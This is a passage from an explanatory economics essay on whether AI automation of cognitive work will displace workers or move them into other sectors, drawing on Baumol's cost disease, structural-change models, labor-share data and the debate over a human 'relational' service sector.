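# Reallocation or displacement: human work when AI automates cognitive labor across sectors

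## What the question asks: tasks, sectors and shares of income

In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, compared with fewer than 2 percent today. The USDA Economic Research Service (2022) found that farm output rose by nearly 187 percent between 1948 and 2017 while hours worked on farms fell by 83 percent. Output per hour of farm labor therefore rose about seventeenfold, although chemicals and bought-in services account for part of the gain. Total employment did not collapse. People left the farms for factories, and later for offices, shops, schools and hospitals. Economists call this long-run shift of employment and spending between parts of the economy structural transformation, and it is the obvious precedent for how artificial intelligence might affect workers as it spreads.

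The precedent depends on older machines being able to do only a narrow range of tasks. A combine harvester cuts wheat but cannot keep a factory's books or teach a child to read, so people who left the harvest could do those jobs instead. AI may not leave displaced workers such alternatives, because a system that reads, writes, calculates and programs is useful in hospitals, banks and factory offices, and it reaches all of them within the same few years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers what follows in the extreme case where machines can perform every task a human can, with AI doing the cognitive tasks and AI plus advanced robots doing the physical ones.

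Even the cognitive half of that would be large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI developer Anthropic, divides American work into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others, from construction to hands-on personal services. The cognitive group is larger. If AI pushes people out of it, the smaller part of the economy will have to absorb them, whereas farm workers were a minority in 1900 and the sectors that had to absorb them employed the majority.

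The most relevant AI products here are agents, programs that take an instruction and then work through many steps on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can do office tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, organizing a calendar, researching a topic and drafting the summary, analyzing data, and installing and testing software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the best model succeeded around half the time on software tasks of about five hours. By November the figure was about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays press coverage of METR's update. Models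 still fell short of people where the work called for judgment and had no checkable answer. These estimates are rough, and Cotra gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a model with a central estimate of 12. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Tests on ordinary office work show more modest results. The research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Asked whether AI could do their colleagues' jobs, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) then tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2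 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Eleven tasks at one small research organization are weak evidence about the whole economy, but it is believable that an agent that completes two-thirds of an assignment saves a good deal of labor and still leaves someone to find and fix the rest.

### Tasks, occupations and sectors

All these tests concern tasks, but people often read them as results about jobs. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A job is a bundle of tasks. An occupation is a class of jobs with similar bundles (nurse, electrician, accountant), while a sector is a class of producers that sell similar things (health care, construction, banking). One occupation can span many sectors, and an accountant on a hospital's payroll works in the health sector. Farm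 machinery eliminated most jobs in one sector, whereas AI affects occupations found in nearly every sector, so a bookkeeper who loses work at a hospital will face the same pressure at a bank.

AI also does less than it could. Korinek and colleagues account for this by splitting each task into instances, which are single performances such as one contract review. In their middle scenario for the start of 2030, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, but firms use it on only 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI is involved in 12 percent of the work. People still do part of that 12 percent, but faster than before.

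### How demand responds to prices and incomes

What happens to people whose tasks are automated depends heavily on what buyers do with the money they save. Economists who study automation repeatedly use two measures of demand.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers or producers replace one good or task with another when relative prices change. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 percent. Suppose an insurer spends $50 on tasks that software does and $50 on tasks that people do, and the price of the software tasks halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, the insurer's use of software relative to human work rises by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2). Because each unit of software costs half as much, spending on software falls to about 70 cents for every dollar spent on people, and the human share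 of the budget rises from 50 to 59 percent. With an elasticity of 2, relative use of software quadruples, spending on software becomes twice spending on people, and the human share falls to 33 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the budget stays evenly split.

Economists call goods or tasks with an elasticity below 1 gross complements. When one becomes relatively more expensive, it takes a larger share of spending. This pattern of demand helps produce the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth absorb a growing share of an economy's spending and workers. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 across tasks, but acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. That range matters because whether the insurer's staff gain or lose depends on which side of 1 the elasticity falls.

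Within a single task, however, the same model assumes that a machine and a person are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper gets the work. One can therefore consistently hold that AI will replace people completely at document review and that cheap document review will make the rest of a lawyer's work more valuable. People who seem to disagree about whether AI "replaces" or "complements" workers are sometimes talking about different levels, the single task and the combination of tasks.

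Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for a good rises when income rises by 1 percent. Suppose a household with an income of $1,000 a week spends $200 on food and $100 on music lessons, and its income then grows by 10 percent. If the income elasticity of food is 0.5, food spending rises to $210 and food's share of income falls from 20 to about 19 percent. If the elasticity of music lessons is 1.5, spending on lessons rises to $115 and their share rises from 10 to about 10.5 percent. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, explains the decline of farm employment largely in this way. Food became cheap and people became richer, but they could eat only so much, so they spent their extra money on other things and workers moved into producing those.

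### Losing a task, a job or a share of income

When people argue about whether AI will "take" work, they may mean any of three losses, and one can happen without the others.

A worker can lose a task and keep the job. This is displacement in the narrow sense, and it can raise or lower pay. Imas recounts a framework by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that contrasts bookkeeping clerks with warehouse workers. Accounting software took over the clerks' simpler tasks. The remaining work was more specialized, so fewer people qualified for it, and wages rose. In warehouses, inventory systems took over the harder tasks, so more people could do the job, employment grew and wages fell. We therefore can't tell from the number of tasks automated which workers ended up better off.

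Automating tasks eliminates a job when the employer no longer needs a worker for the tasks that make it up, or needs fewer people to do the tasks that remain. The effect on the economy as a whole depends on whether the people who lose their jobs find other work, and at what pay. Their movement to other tasks, occupations or sectors is called reallocation. If reallocation keeps pace with job losses, the economy can lose a large number of jobs and still have full employment.

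Labor's share of income is the part of national income that pays for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. Economic models usually put the labor share at about 60 percent for the United States, but the level depends on what one counts. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 52.9 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The bureau's later note, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, revised the figure down slightly. That series leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and households, and it includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labor. A Commerce Department measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, stood at 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to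 Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Comparing either figure with the 60 percent in the models would wrongly suggest that the labor share had collapsed. Within each series, though, the share is at or near its lowest on record, and the series alone do not show why.

A falling labor share sounds like falling wages. It need not be, and the reason is an identity, a relation that holds by definition:

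wage = labor share × output per worker

"Wage" here means average pay per worker, including benefits. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labor share is 60 percent, so the average wage is $60,000. If AI raises output per worker by half, to $150,000, while the labor share falls to 45 percent, the average wage rises 12.5 percent, to $67,500. Capital income per worker more than doubles, from $40,000 to $82,500. Workers are better off than before but have fallen far behind the owners of capital. If output per worker had risen by less than a third, the same drop in the labor share would have cut the average wage.

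In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. On those figures, total pay for work is about 1 percent lower than it would be without AI (1.32 × 0.45 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.99), so practically the whole gain goes to capital. An average also reveals little about particular workers, because in the same scenario wages are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations than they would otherwise be and 34 percent higher in all others.

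Something milder is already visible in official data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.2 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1 percent.

### What moved people off the farms

Past reallocation required work that machines did not do, demand for that work, and time for people to move into it. The shift out of farm work met all these conditions, though not in every decade.

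Displaced farm workers could find other work because mechanization affected only some kinds of labor. As tractors and chemicals reduced the need for farm workers, jobs grew in nearby towns and cities, and *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) shows that farm families gradually took them. About a third of farm operators had substantial off-farm work in 1930, and by the early 2000s, 93 percent of farm households had some off-farm income. Some of the new jobs consisted of tasks that had not existed before, a process economists call reinstatement. Whether AI will leave comparable work for people to move into is the most contested of the conditions. Korinek and colleagues assume it will, since their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and they stop at 2030 largely for that reason. According to Imas, Autor and Thompson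 also consider a future in which human expertise loses all economic value. Earlier episodes of automation would be a poor guide to that future.

The demand for former farmers' new work came from consumers. Dimitri and colleagues describe households that spent a shrinking share of their income on food, which left more to spend on the goods and services those workers now provided. For this to happen again, people have to want things that machines do not provide and have the income to pay for them.

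The phrase "workers moved to other sectors" tends to obscure how long such a move takes. Farming employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900, 21.5 percent in 1930, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000. Of these periods, the share fell fastest in the first, by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. Leaving farming became harder in the 1930s. Farm incomes were low even by the standards of the Depression and there were few other jobs to take, so Congress began to prop up farm prices in 1933. From 1930 to 1945 the farm share fell at little more than half its earlier pace.

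In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Demand for workers in other occupations rises, and their wages are much higher than they would have been without AI. Even so, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, because changing occupations, for example from software engineer to electrician, takes more than a few months.

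## How uneven productivity growth moves workers into slower sectors

A software engineer who retrains as an electrician moves from work that machines have made much faster to work that they have barely changed. Economists expected this kind of move long before AI. The standard account comes from the American economist William Baumol, who was trying to explain why large cities kept running short of money. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) modeled the economy as two sectors, one with rising productivity and one without, and worked out what would happen to costs and jobs in each.

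### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol assigned activities to the fast or slow sector by whether buyers value the labor itself or only what it produces. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing those hours. In teaching or live music, the labor is much of what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of work to perform, and audiences would object to any attempt to use less.

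In the model, an hour of work in the slow sector always produces the same amount. In the fast sector, output per hour grows at a steady rate, say 2 percent a year. Wages are the only cost, and hourly pay is the same in both sectors, because a sector that paid less would eventually lose its workers. Baumol also assumes that pay rises in step with productivity in the fast sector, so everyone's pay rises 2 percent a year.

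In the fast sector, the extra output covers the raise, so the cost of each unit stays the same. The slow sector has no extra output, so its unit cost rises by 2 percent a year without limit. An hour's pay therefore buys as many music lessons as before, and more air conditioners each year. The ratio of costs between the sectors would be the same for any other path of wages, as long as both sectors paid the same.

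Higher costs alone don't move workers into the slow sector. If buyers keep dividing their spending in the same proportions, they buy steadily less of the slow good relative to the fast one, and each sector's share of workers stays the same. Workers move into the slow sector only if buyers cut back less than this as the slow good becomes more expensive. They may do so because they are not very sensitive to its price, because they want more of it as they grow richer, or because a government subsidizes it.

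Baumol considered the case in which the two sectors' outputs keep a fixed ratio. Each year the fast sector needs fewer people to maintain that ratio, and the rest move to the slow sector, until practically everyone works there. If half the workforce starts in each sector and productivity in the fast one grows by 2 percent a year, two-thirds of workers are in the slow sector after 35 years. Growth in total output falls from 1 percent a year to about 0.66 percent, because fewer people work where productivity is rising. Economists call this slowdown cost disease.

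Some slow activities shrank instead. Baumol mentioned handmade pottery, the theater and large houses that took a great deal of labor to run, which all lost customers as their costs rose. He also said that the mass media, where productivity had made very large gains, had created close substitutes for live performance. So even in the original model, a slow sector absorbs workers only if customers are reluctant to give up what it produces.

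### The employment-ratio formula

Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural Change in a Multisector Model of Growth*, extended the argument to any number of sectors and added capital. Their sectors use the same production methods and differ only in how fast productivity grows, where productivity means output per combined unit of labor and capital. Workers and capital move freely. When people become richer, they increase their spending on everything in the same proportion, so income effects play no part. For any two sectors that produce consumer goods, Ngai and Pissarides then derive a simple rule:

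growth rate of (slow-sector jobs ÷ fast-sector jobs) = (1 − ε) × productivity gap

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' goods, and the productivity gap is the fast sector's annual productivity growth minus the slow sector's.

The rule follows from how buyers react to prices. Competing firms pass productivity gains on to customers as lower prices, so the relative price of the slow good rises at the same rate as the gap in productivity growth. Buyers then reduce the quantity of the slow good, relative to the fast one, by ε times the gap. Relative spending on the slow good therefore grows by (1 − ε) times the gap, and relative employment changes with it.

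Suppose the two sectors start with equal employment, ε is 0.5, and the gap is 4 percent a year. The ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers then grows by 2 percent a year. With continuous compounding, it reaches about 1.82 (e^0.6) after 30 years, so about 65 percent of workers are in the slow sector.

AI could open a much wider gap in productivity growth. If the gap were 30 percent a year, the fast sector's productivity would rise about 20-fold relative to the slow sector's within ten years. The ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector jobs would grow by 15 percent a year and reach about 4.48 (e^1.5), leaving about 82 percent of workers in the slow sector. On average, 3.2 percent of the workforce would have to change sector every year, nearly five times the pace at which Americans left farming between 1900 and 1930. This pace is possible in the model because it assumes that workers move instantly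 and at no cost.

The slow sector's share of workers depends heavily on ε. The table gives that share at the end of each period, starting from 50 percent.

| Elasticity between the goods (ε) | Gap of 4% a year for 30 years | Gap of 30% a year for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 5% |

When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the flow reverses and workers move toward the sector with faster productivity growth, because buyers readily give up the good whose productivity grows more slowly. Ngai and Pissarides give the example of typewriters and electronic word processors, which do much the same job. Labor would move to the makers of word processors, where productivity grew faster. Ngai and Pissarides think elasticities are typically low between broad categories, such as manufactured goods and services, and high between close rivals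 within a category.

Both can be true of the same service at once. If families see an AI tutor as a good replacement for a human one, cheap AI tutoring takes business from human tutors, even if families spend a larger share of their budgets on education overall.

When ε is below 1, a sector gains workers only while its productivity grows more slowly than the spending-weighted average across sectors. That average falls as spending shifts toward slow sectors, so a sector with middling growth that used to be below the average ends up above it and starts to lose workers. A sector that takes in displaced workers today may therefore lose them later. Ngai and Pissarides see this pattern in the rise and later decline of manufacturing employment.

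### What happened in American industries

In 2008, the economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on American industry data for 1948 to 2001. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) cites that work as evidence that several service industries with almost no productivity growth expanded their share of jobs or of output by value. Nordhaus estimated that this shift lowered annual productivity growth by 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points, depending on the method.

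Duernecker and colleagues repeated the exercise with 63 industries over 1949 to 2019. They calculated how fast productivity would have grown if each industry had kept its share of the economy from around 1950, and compared that with actual growth. Productivity of labor and capital combined grew by 0.57 percent a year and would have grown by 0.81 percent with the old mix of industries, a drag of 0.24 percentage points. For labor productivity, the drag was 0.16 points. Their estimates are lower than Nordhaus's partly because they cover more recent years, when the drag was weak, and partly because they adjust hours for workers' skills. The drag on combined productivity peaked at 0.48 points a year in the 1980s and had fallen to 0.13 in the 2010s.

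These losses are modest for a very large movement of labor, and they do not mean that the economy would have done better to keep people in the fast sectors. Filippucci, Gal and Schief show why in *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, using a model much like the one above. If workers can't leave the fast sector, it produces more than people want at current prices, its prices collapse, and the slow sector's output stays scarce. In the ten-year example, with a gap of 30 percent a year, ε of 0.5 and no productivity growth in the slow sector, their equations imply that total consumption rises to about 2.7 times its starting level if workers move freely, but only to about 1.9 times if nobody moves. Delay in reallocation therefore hurts consumers as well as the workers who are waiting to move.

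The American data also show that it is uncertain which sectors will be slow. Baumol used retailing as a leading example of work that could not become steadily more productive. But Duernecker and colleagues find that labor productivity in retail grew by 2.1 percent a year over the postwar period, slightly faster than in the goods sector. Productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the industry that includes the horn quintet, spectator sports and museums, which counts as one of the faster services. Of 37 service industries, 11 dropped from the faster group to the slower one between the first and second halves of the period, and 4 moved up.

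Productivity grew slowly until 2019 in some services that consist largely of work AI can now speed up. Labor productivity grew by 0.4 percent a year in legal services, 0.65 percent in education, and 0.8 percent in banking and in computer systems design. It grew by 0.1 percent in hospitals and nursing homes, where much more of the work is physical. The true rates may be higher, because improvements in the quality of services are hard to measure. If AI makes lawyers and programmers far more productive, some of the services that lagged will catch up, leaving fewer slow sectors.

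Health care is the obvious candidate to absorb workers for now. According to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), jobs in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. Baumol's model predicts a shift in this direction, but aging populations and treatment backlogs would have raised hiring anyway.

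Duernecker and colleagues have a more troubling result for anyone who counts on slow services to absorb workers. They divided services into a faster group, whose labor productivity grew by 2.35 percent a year, and a slower group, whose productivity grew by 0.33 percent. They found that goods and services as a whole are complements, as Baumol's account requires, but that the two groups of services are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. Spending on the slower group grew relative to the faster group until about 1970. After that, the slower group's relative price rose more steeply and the spending ratio leveled off, even though rising household incomes by themselves favored the slower services.

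In their model, services with slower productivity growth take over the economy in the long run only if their productivity still grows fast enough. Below a certain rate, households replace them with services whose productivity grows faster, until their share of spending falls to zero. This rules out Baumol's drift toward zero economic growth, but it also means that workers can lose their jobs in a service whose productivity lags too far behind. AI would open large productivity gaps between machine-produced and human versions of the same service, where the evidence points to an elasticity of substitution above 1. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag on growth to fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where services with stagnant productivity are expanding strongly.

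### Sector models of AI

Filippucci and colleagues reviewed seven studies of people using AI at work, from call-center staff to programmers. The average reported productivity gain was 37 percent, or 31 percent without the coding studies, and they assume 30 percent for tasks that AI can help with. With ε at 0.5, a one-time gain of 30 percent throughout the fast sector would raise the slow sector's share of workers from 50 to about 53 percent, a change few people would notice. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and tested tools that helped with single tasks. Today's agents complete assignments that would take a person days, so an estimate from those years is better read as a lower bound.

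Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, model occupations instead of sectors and let machines replace workers to different degrees in each. In the simplest version of their model, three elasticities determine what happens to pay when AI makes an occupation's output cheaper:

relative wage change = (σ − ψ) ÷ (σ + κ − 1) × relative cost change

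The parameter σ measures how readily employers replace workers with machines within an occupation, ψ measures how readily customers buy more of the occupation's output when its price falls, and κ measures how easily workers change occupation. Suppose AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 12 percent relative to other work, with σ at 2, ψ at 1 and κ at 2. Bookkeepers' relative pay then falls by 4 percent. If workers change occupation more easily, with κ at 5, it falls by only 2 percent, because more bookkeepers leave and the remaining ones become scarcer. If customers respond more strongly to the lower price, with ψ at 3 and κ back at 2, relative pay rises by 4 percent.

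Carpena and Galle then fit a fuller version of the model to American data and estimates of which occupations language models affect. Real wages rise in every occupation, though least for administrative staff and scientific technicians, and total real income grows by 8.7 percent. The economy adjusts more through workers changing occupations than through differences in pay. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a model in which people remain useful in every occupation and many occupations gain something from the technology.

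In the newest of these studies, workers move into the industries where productivity is rising, whereas in Baumol's model they would leave. Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, use an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate firms and households adjust step by step to prices and to one another. It covers 163 industries in 49 countries and regions. Productivity rises only in the digital industries, which include computing, telecommunications and electronics, and it rises there by 35 percent over ten years. Workers enter these industries, mostly from services in the United States and Germany. Hours worked in digital industries rise by 8 to 10 percent for some skill groups in Japan, Brazil, Italy and France, while hours in services generally fall by less than 1 percent.

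This happens even though the elasticities between digital inputs and labor or capital are below 1, at 0.8 or 0.33 depending on the industry. Dueñas and Mandel attribute the flow to a combination of productivity, substitution among inputs and supply-chain adjustments. The contrast probably arises in part because the employment-ratio formula applies to consumer goods, while digital industries also sell to other firms. Ngai and Pissarides found that the formula fits less well for sectors that supply businesses, and not at all for those that make capital goods. An AI boom could therefore draw people into chip making and data centers for a while, even as the customers who use AI need less labor.

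However, the simulation reveals little about displacement, because it fixes the total amount of labor, rules out unemployment, and doesn't let AI take over any tasks. A productivity gain of 35 percent in ten years is also only about 3 percent a year. The simulation does show how much depends on workers' ability to change industry. If they can't change at all, digital industries in many countries end up short of labor by about 8 to 10 percent of their initial hours.

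### When no sector lags behind

If the slow sector's productivity begins to grow as fast as the fast sector's, the gap in the formula falls to zero and workers stop moving between them. Those who have already moved stay, so in the ten-year example 82 percent of workers would remain in the originally slow sector. If robots then made that sector's productivity grow 30 percent a year faster than the other's for ten years, it would catch up completely. The job ratio would return to where it began, and about a third of the workforce would have to move back.

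In the model, if productivity grows equally in every sector, nobody needs to change sector and wages rise with output. This result depends on the assumption that no sector can produce anything without workers, so higher productivity always means more output per hour of work. AI that replaces people is different because it lets a firm expand its output without hiring anyone.

As long as AI can replace people in only some sectors, Baumol's model remains a reasonable guide. A sector that needs almost no human hours is one with extremely fast productivity growth, and its former workers move to sectors where output still requires people. Once AI can replace people in nearly every sector, displaced workers have almost nowhere to go. The model's formula would still give constant employment shares, but only because it assumes everyone has a job.

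Substitution between goods also becomes more dangerous for workers in this setting. In the typewriter example, workers could follow customers from the slow product to the fast one because making word processors still required people. If customers leave human tutors for AI tutors that need hardly any staff, few jobs move with the spending. Reallocation therefore requires a sector that still needs human labor and whose customers will not readily accept a machine-made alternative.

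In 1967, Baumol thought medicine met both conditions because nothing could replace a doctor's personal attention. An AI system that diagnoses and advises as well as a doctor would remove the technical reason for that belief. Doctors would then keep their work only insofar as patients wanted a human doctor and could afford one.

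## How rising incomes shift demand toward human services

Rising incomes can still move workers toward sectors with high income elasticities of demand, such as education and care, even if AI speeds up every sector equally and so stops Baumol's mechanism. If machines can make nearly everything, this income effect may be the main source of demand left for displaced workers.

### Preferences that change with income

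Ngai and Pissarides assumed that preferences are homothetic, meaning that a household with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. With nonhomothetic preferences, a household divides its budget differently as it gets richer, even if prices stay the same.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, built preferences of this kind into a growth model. For services and manufactured goods, their result adds an income term to the price effect of the last section:

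growth of (services spending ÷ manufactures spending) = (1 − ε) × (growth of relative price + d × growth of real consumption)

As before, ε is the elasticity of substitution. The relative price is the price of services compared with that of manufactures, and d measures how much more strongly demand for services responds to income than demand for manufactures does. If d is zero, only prices matter. Employment follows spending as long as labor's share of each sector's revenue stays the same. This is a poor assumption for AI, though it is safe for most of the past.

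In one estimate, ε is 0.5, and d is 0.21 for services and −0.89 for farm goods. If real consumption grows by 3 percent a year for 50 years and relative prices never change, spending relative to manufactures rises by about 17 percent for services and falls by about half for farm goods.

These estimates come from 39 countries, including Ghana, India, South Korea and the United States, with an average of 42 years of data for each. Comin and colleagues also used surveys of American households from 1999 to 2010. In these surveys, an average household that spent 10 percent more in total spent about 4 percent more on food at home, 8 percent more on manufactured goods and 12 percent more on services. The pattern was about equally strong for households above and below the median income, and it was very similar among Indian households. In many older models, this shift toward services fades quickly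 as people get richer, so under those models it could not have moved many workers in countries that were already rich.

Comin and colleagues then calculated how much of the movement of workers within countries came from prices and how much from income. Prices alone accounted for 2 percent of the predicted shift between farming and manufacturing, and for 27 percent of the shift between manufacturing and services. They concluded that income explains over 73 percent of structural change. In a 2019 version of the paper, they had put the figure at over 75 percent, and Imas quotes that number.

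How much of the shift toward services comes from rising incomes rather than changing prices depends on the model. In rich OECD countries, prices alone accounted for 36 percent of the shift between manufacturing and services. The economist Timo Boppart, who studied only the United States, found that income and prices contributed about equally. His estimate for prices is higher partly because buyers of services in his model become less sensitive to price as the economy grows.

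Services have become more expensive relative to goods, yet people buy relatively more of them. This is odd if only prices matter, and it is one of the facts that led economists to turn to income effects. But *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level* shows that a model can reproduce this pattern in American data without income effects if it separates service industries with fast productivity growth from the rest. This makes the "three-quarters" estimate less certain than it sounds, though income probably matters a great deal, since household surveys show its effect directly.

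### Richer households buy more labor

Demand can shift toward services without shifting toward human work. In the household data, services include rent, utilities and television subscriptions as well as health care and restaurant meals. How growth affects workers depends on how much labor goes into each thing people buy.

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer households in the United States devote a larger share of their spending to labor-intensive goods and services, so economic growth by itself raises the labor share. He used tables of what industries buy from one another, available every five years from 1982 to 2012, to count the labor that goes into each product, including the work of suppliers. He then matched the results to household spending.

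A simple example shows how large this effect might be. Suppose households split their spending equally between restaurant meals, with a labor share of 70 percent, and electronics, with a labor share of 50 percent, so the overall labor share is 60 percent. If the income elasticity is 1.2 for meals and 0.8 for electronics, doubling incomes raises meals to about 57 percent of spending and the overall labor share to 61.4 percent. That gain disappears if technology lowers the labor share of each product by 1.4 percentage points over the same period.

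Hubmer found that in the United States, technology pushed the labor share down by more than rising incomes pushed it up. Some economists think changes in national accounting exaggerate the fall, but in any case demand for labor-intensive goods was not strong enough to raise the labor share.

So far, even highly automated products have required a lot of human work. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell put labor's share of American computers and electronics at about half, counting the supply chain. Part of the price of a laptop therefore pays workers today, but none of it would if AI and robots could run the whole supply chain. Spending would then support jobs only where customers want a person to be involved.

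### The case for a relational sector

Imas thinks there will be many such customers. He calls the part of the economy that serves them the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose buyers value that a human provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and craft. In his account, automation makes ordinary goods cheap, which raises real incomes, and richer people spend more of their money on relational services. In a technical note, Imas models this with the same kind of preferences that Comin and colleagues used, in an economy whose sectors differ in productivity growth. In this model, the automated sectors shrink as a share of the economy and the relational sector grows.

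This model requires demand for the relational sector to have a high income elasticity. Imas offers some evidence from the 2022 Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth. The ratio was much larger for entertainment, education and eating out. But these categories are broad. Parents who pay for an expensive school may want its teachers, its buildings or its reputation, and the survey doesn't record which.

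Imas also has a psychological explanation for why people won't tire of relational goods. People want things partly because others want them and can't have them, and more output doesn't satisfy a desire that depends on comparison. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much when they learned that a random subset of people would be unable to get the product. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone.

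A second experiment, with Graelin Mandel, tested whether AI-made goods can have the same appeal. Participants bid real money for art prints. Some learned that the print was the only copy and others that it was one of many, and the descriptions also varied in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made work but 21 percent to that of AI-generated work. Imas concludes that buyers see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, no matter how few copies the seller promises.

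The result supports the idea that human involvement can be worth money in itself. It is weaker evidence about how many people could earn a living that way. Art is a favorable case, because buyers of art have always cared who made it. The 44 percent figure also measures the extra value of owning the only copy, and most nurses and teachers don't sell exclusivity. The theory requires richer people to spend a larger share of their income on human work, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

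Imas uses Starbucks as a business example. Making coffee is easy to mechanize, and the company had spent years automating its shops and standardizing the work. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said customers stayed longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. Only the handwritten notes need a person, and one company's change of strategy can't show how much customers would pay to keep the barista.

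Imas claims only that the labor share won't fall to zero, because enough spending will move to work that people want other people to do. He thinks the share may well shrink. He also restricts the argument to rich economies. Countries that make ordinary goods for rich customers could lose that business to machines without having the income to support a large relational sector of their own.

### Machines also give people new things to buy

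Trammell accepts that richer people at any given time buy more human services than poorer people, but he doubts that this predicts what everyone will buy after a long period of growth. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that their neighbors can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, while a song always takes a singer's time. They predict that people will eventually spend nearly all their income on singers.

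In a reply published beneath Imas's essay, Trammell pointed out that people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. If income alone determined what they bought, they would spend far more on performers than they do. They spend almost nothing on singers, and the whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1 percent of American GDP, with wages in the sector amounting to less than 0.6 percent. Trammell's explanation is that inventors kept producing things, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could replace.

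Soft drinks are a modern example of this argument. Trammell notes that original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, even though soda sales per person grew enormously. Companies developed hundreds of other drinks, and each took some customers. If all the extra soda had been 7Up, people would have grown tired of it and Coke would have become relatively more valuable. Human services could similarly lose market share to a growing range of machine-made products, even if none of them imitates a human exactly.

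Imas has two replies. The first is that tailors and other artisans declined when most households were poor and were bound to choose a machine-made shirt at a fraction of the price. Once such goods are cheap enough, people can afford to care who makes things. The second is that performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor's job includes insurance forms, phone calls and talking to patients. If AI does everything except deliver the diagnosis, and patients will pay more to hear it from a person, Imas counts the job as relational. By his count, education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans.

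Each side has chosen a measure that suits its conclusion. Performers are a tiny group, and people plainly value human contact in other services too. But the 50 million include many workers whose customers care only about the result, such as hospital billing staff. A patient may want a human to explain a cancer diagnosis but be happy to get a repeat prescription from a machine. Nobody has measured how much of the spending in these sectors depends on a person being there.

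### A two-good example

The disagreement becomes clearer with numbers. Trammell uses a simple formula for how much a person benefits from machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

benefit = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In the formula, the first bit of machine-made goods is worth ten times as much as the first bit of human services, and a person could live well without any human services. But each further unit of either good adds less benefit than the one before, and the total benefit from machine-made goods can never exceed 10, a pattern economists call satiation.

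Suppose everyone has the same income and the supply of human services stays fixed at one unit per person, while the supply of machine-made goods grows. Each good's price is proportional to the benefit people get from the last unit. When each person has one unit of machine-made goods, people spend 9 percent of their money on human services. When machine output quadruples, its price relative to human services falls by 95 percent. This price drop outweighs the increase in quantity, so people spend less of their money on machine-made goods and the share spent on human services rises to 33 percent.

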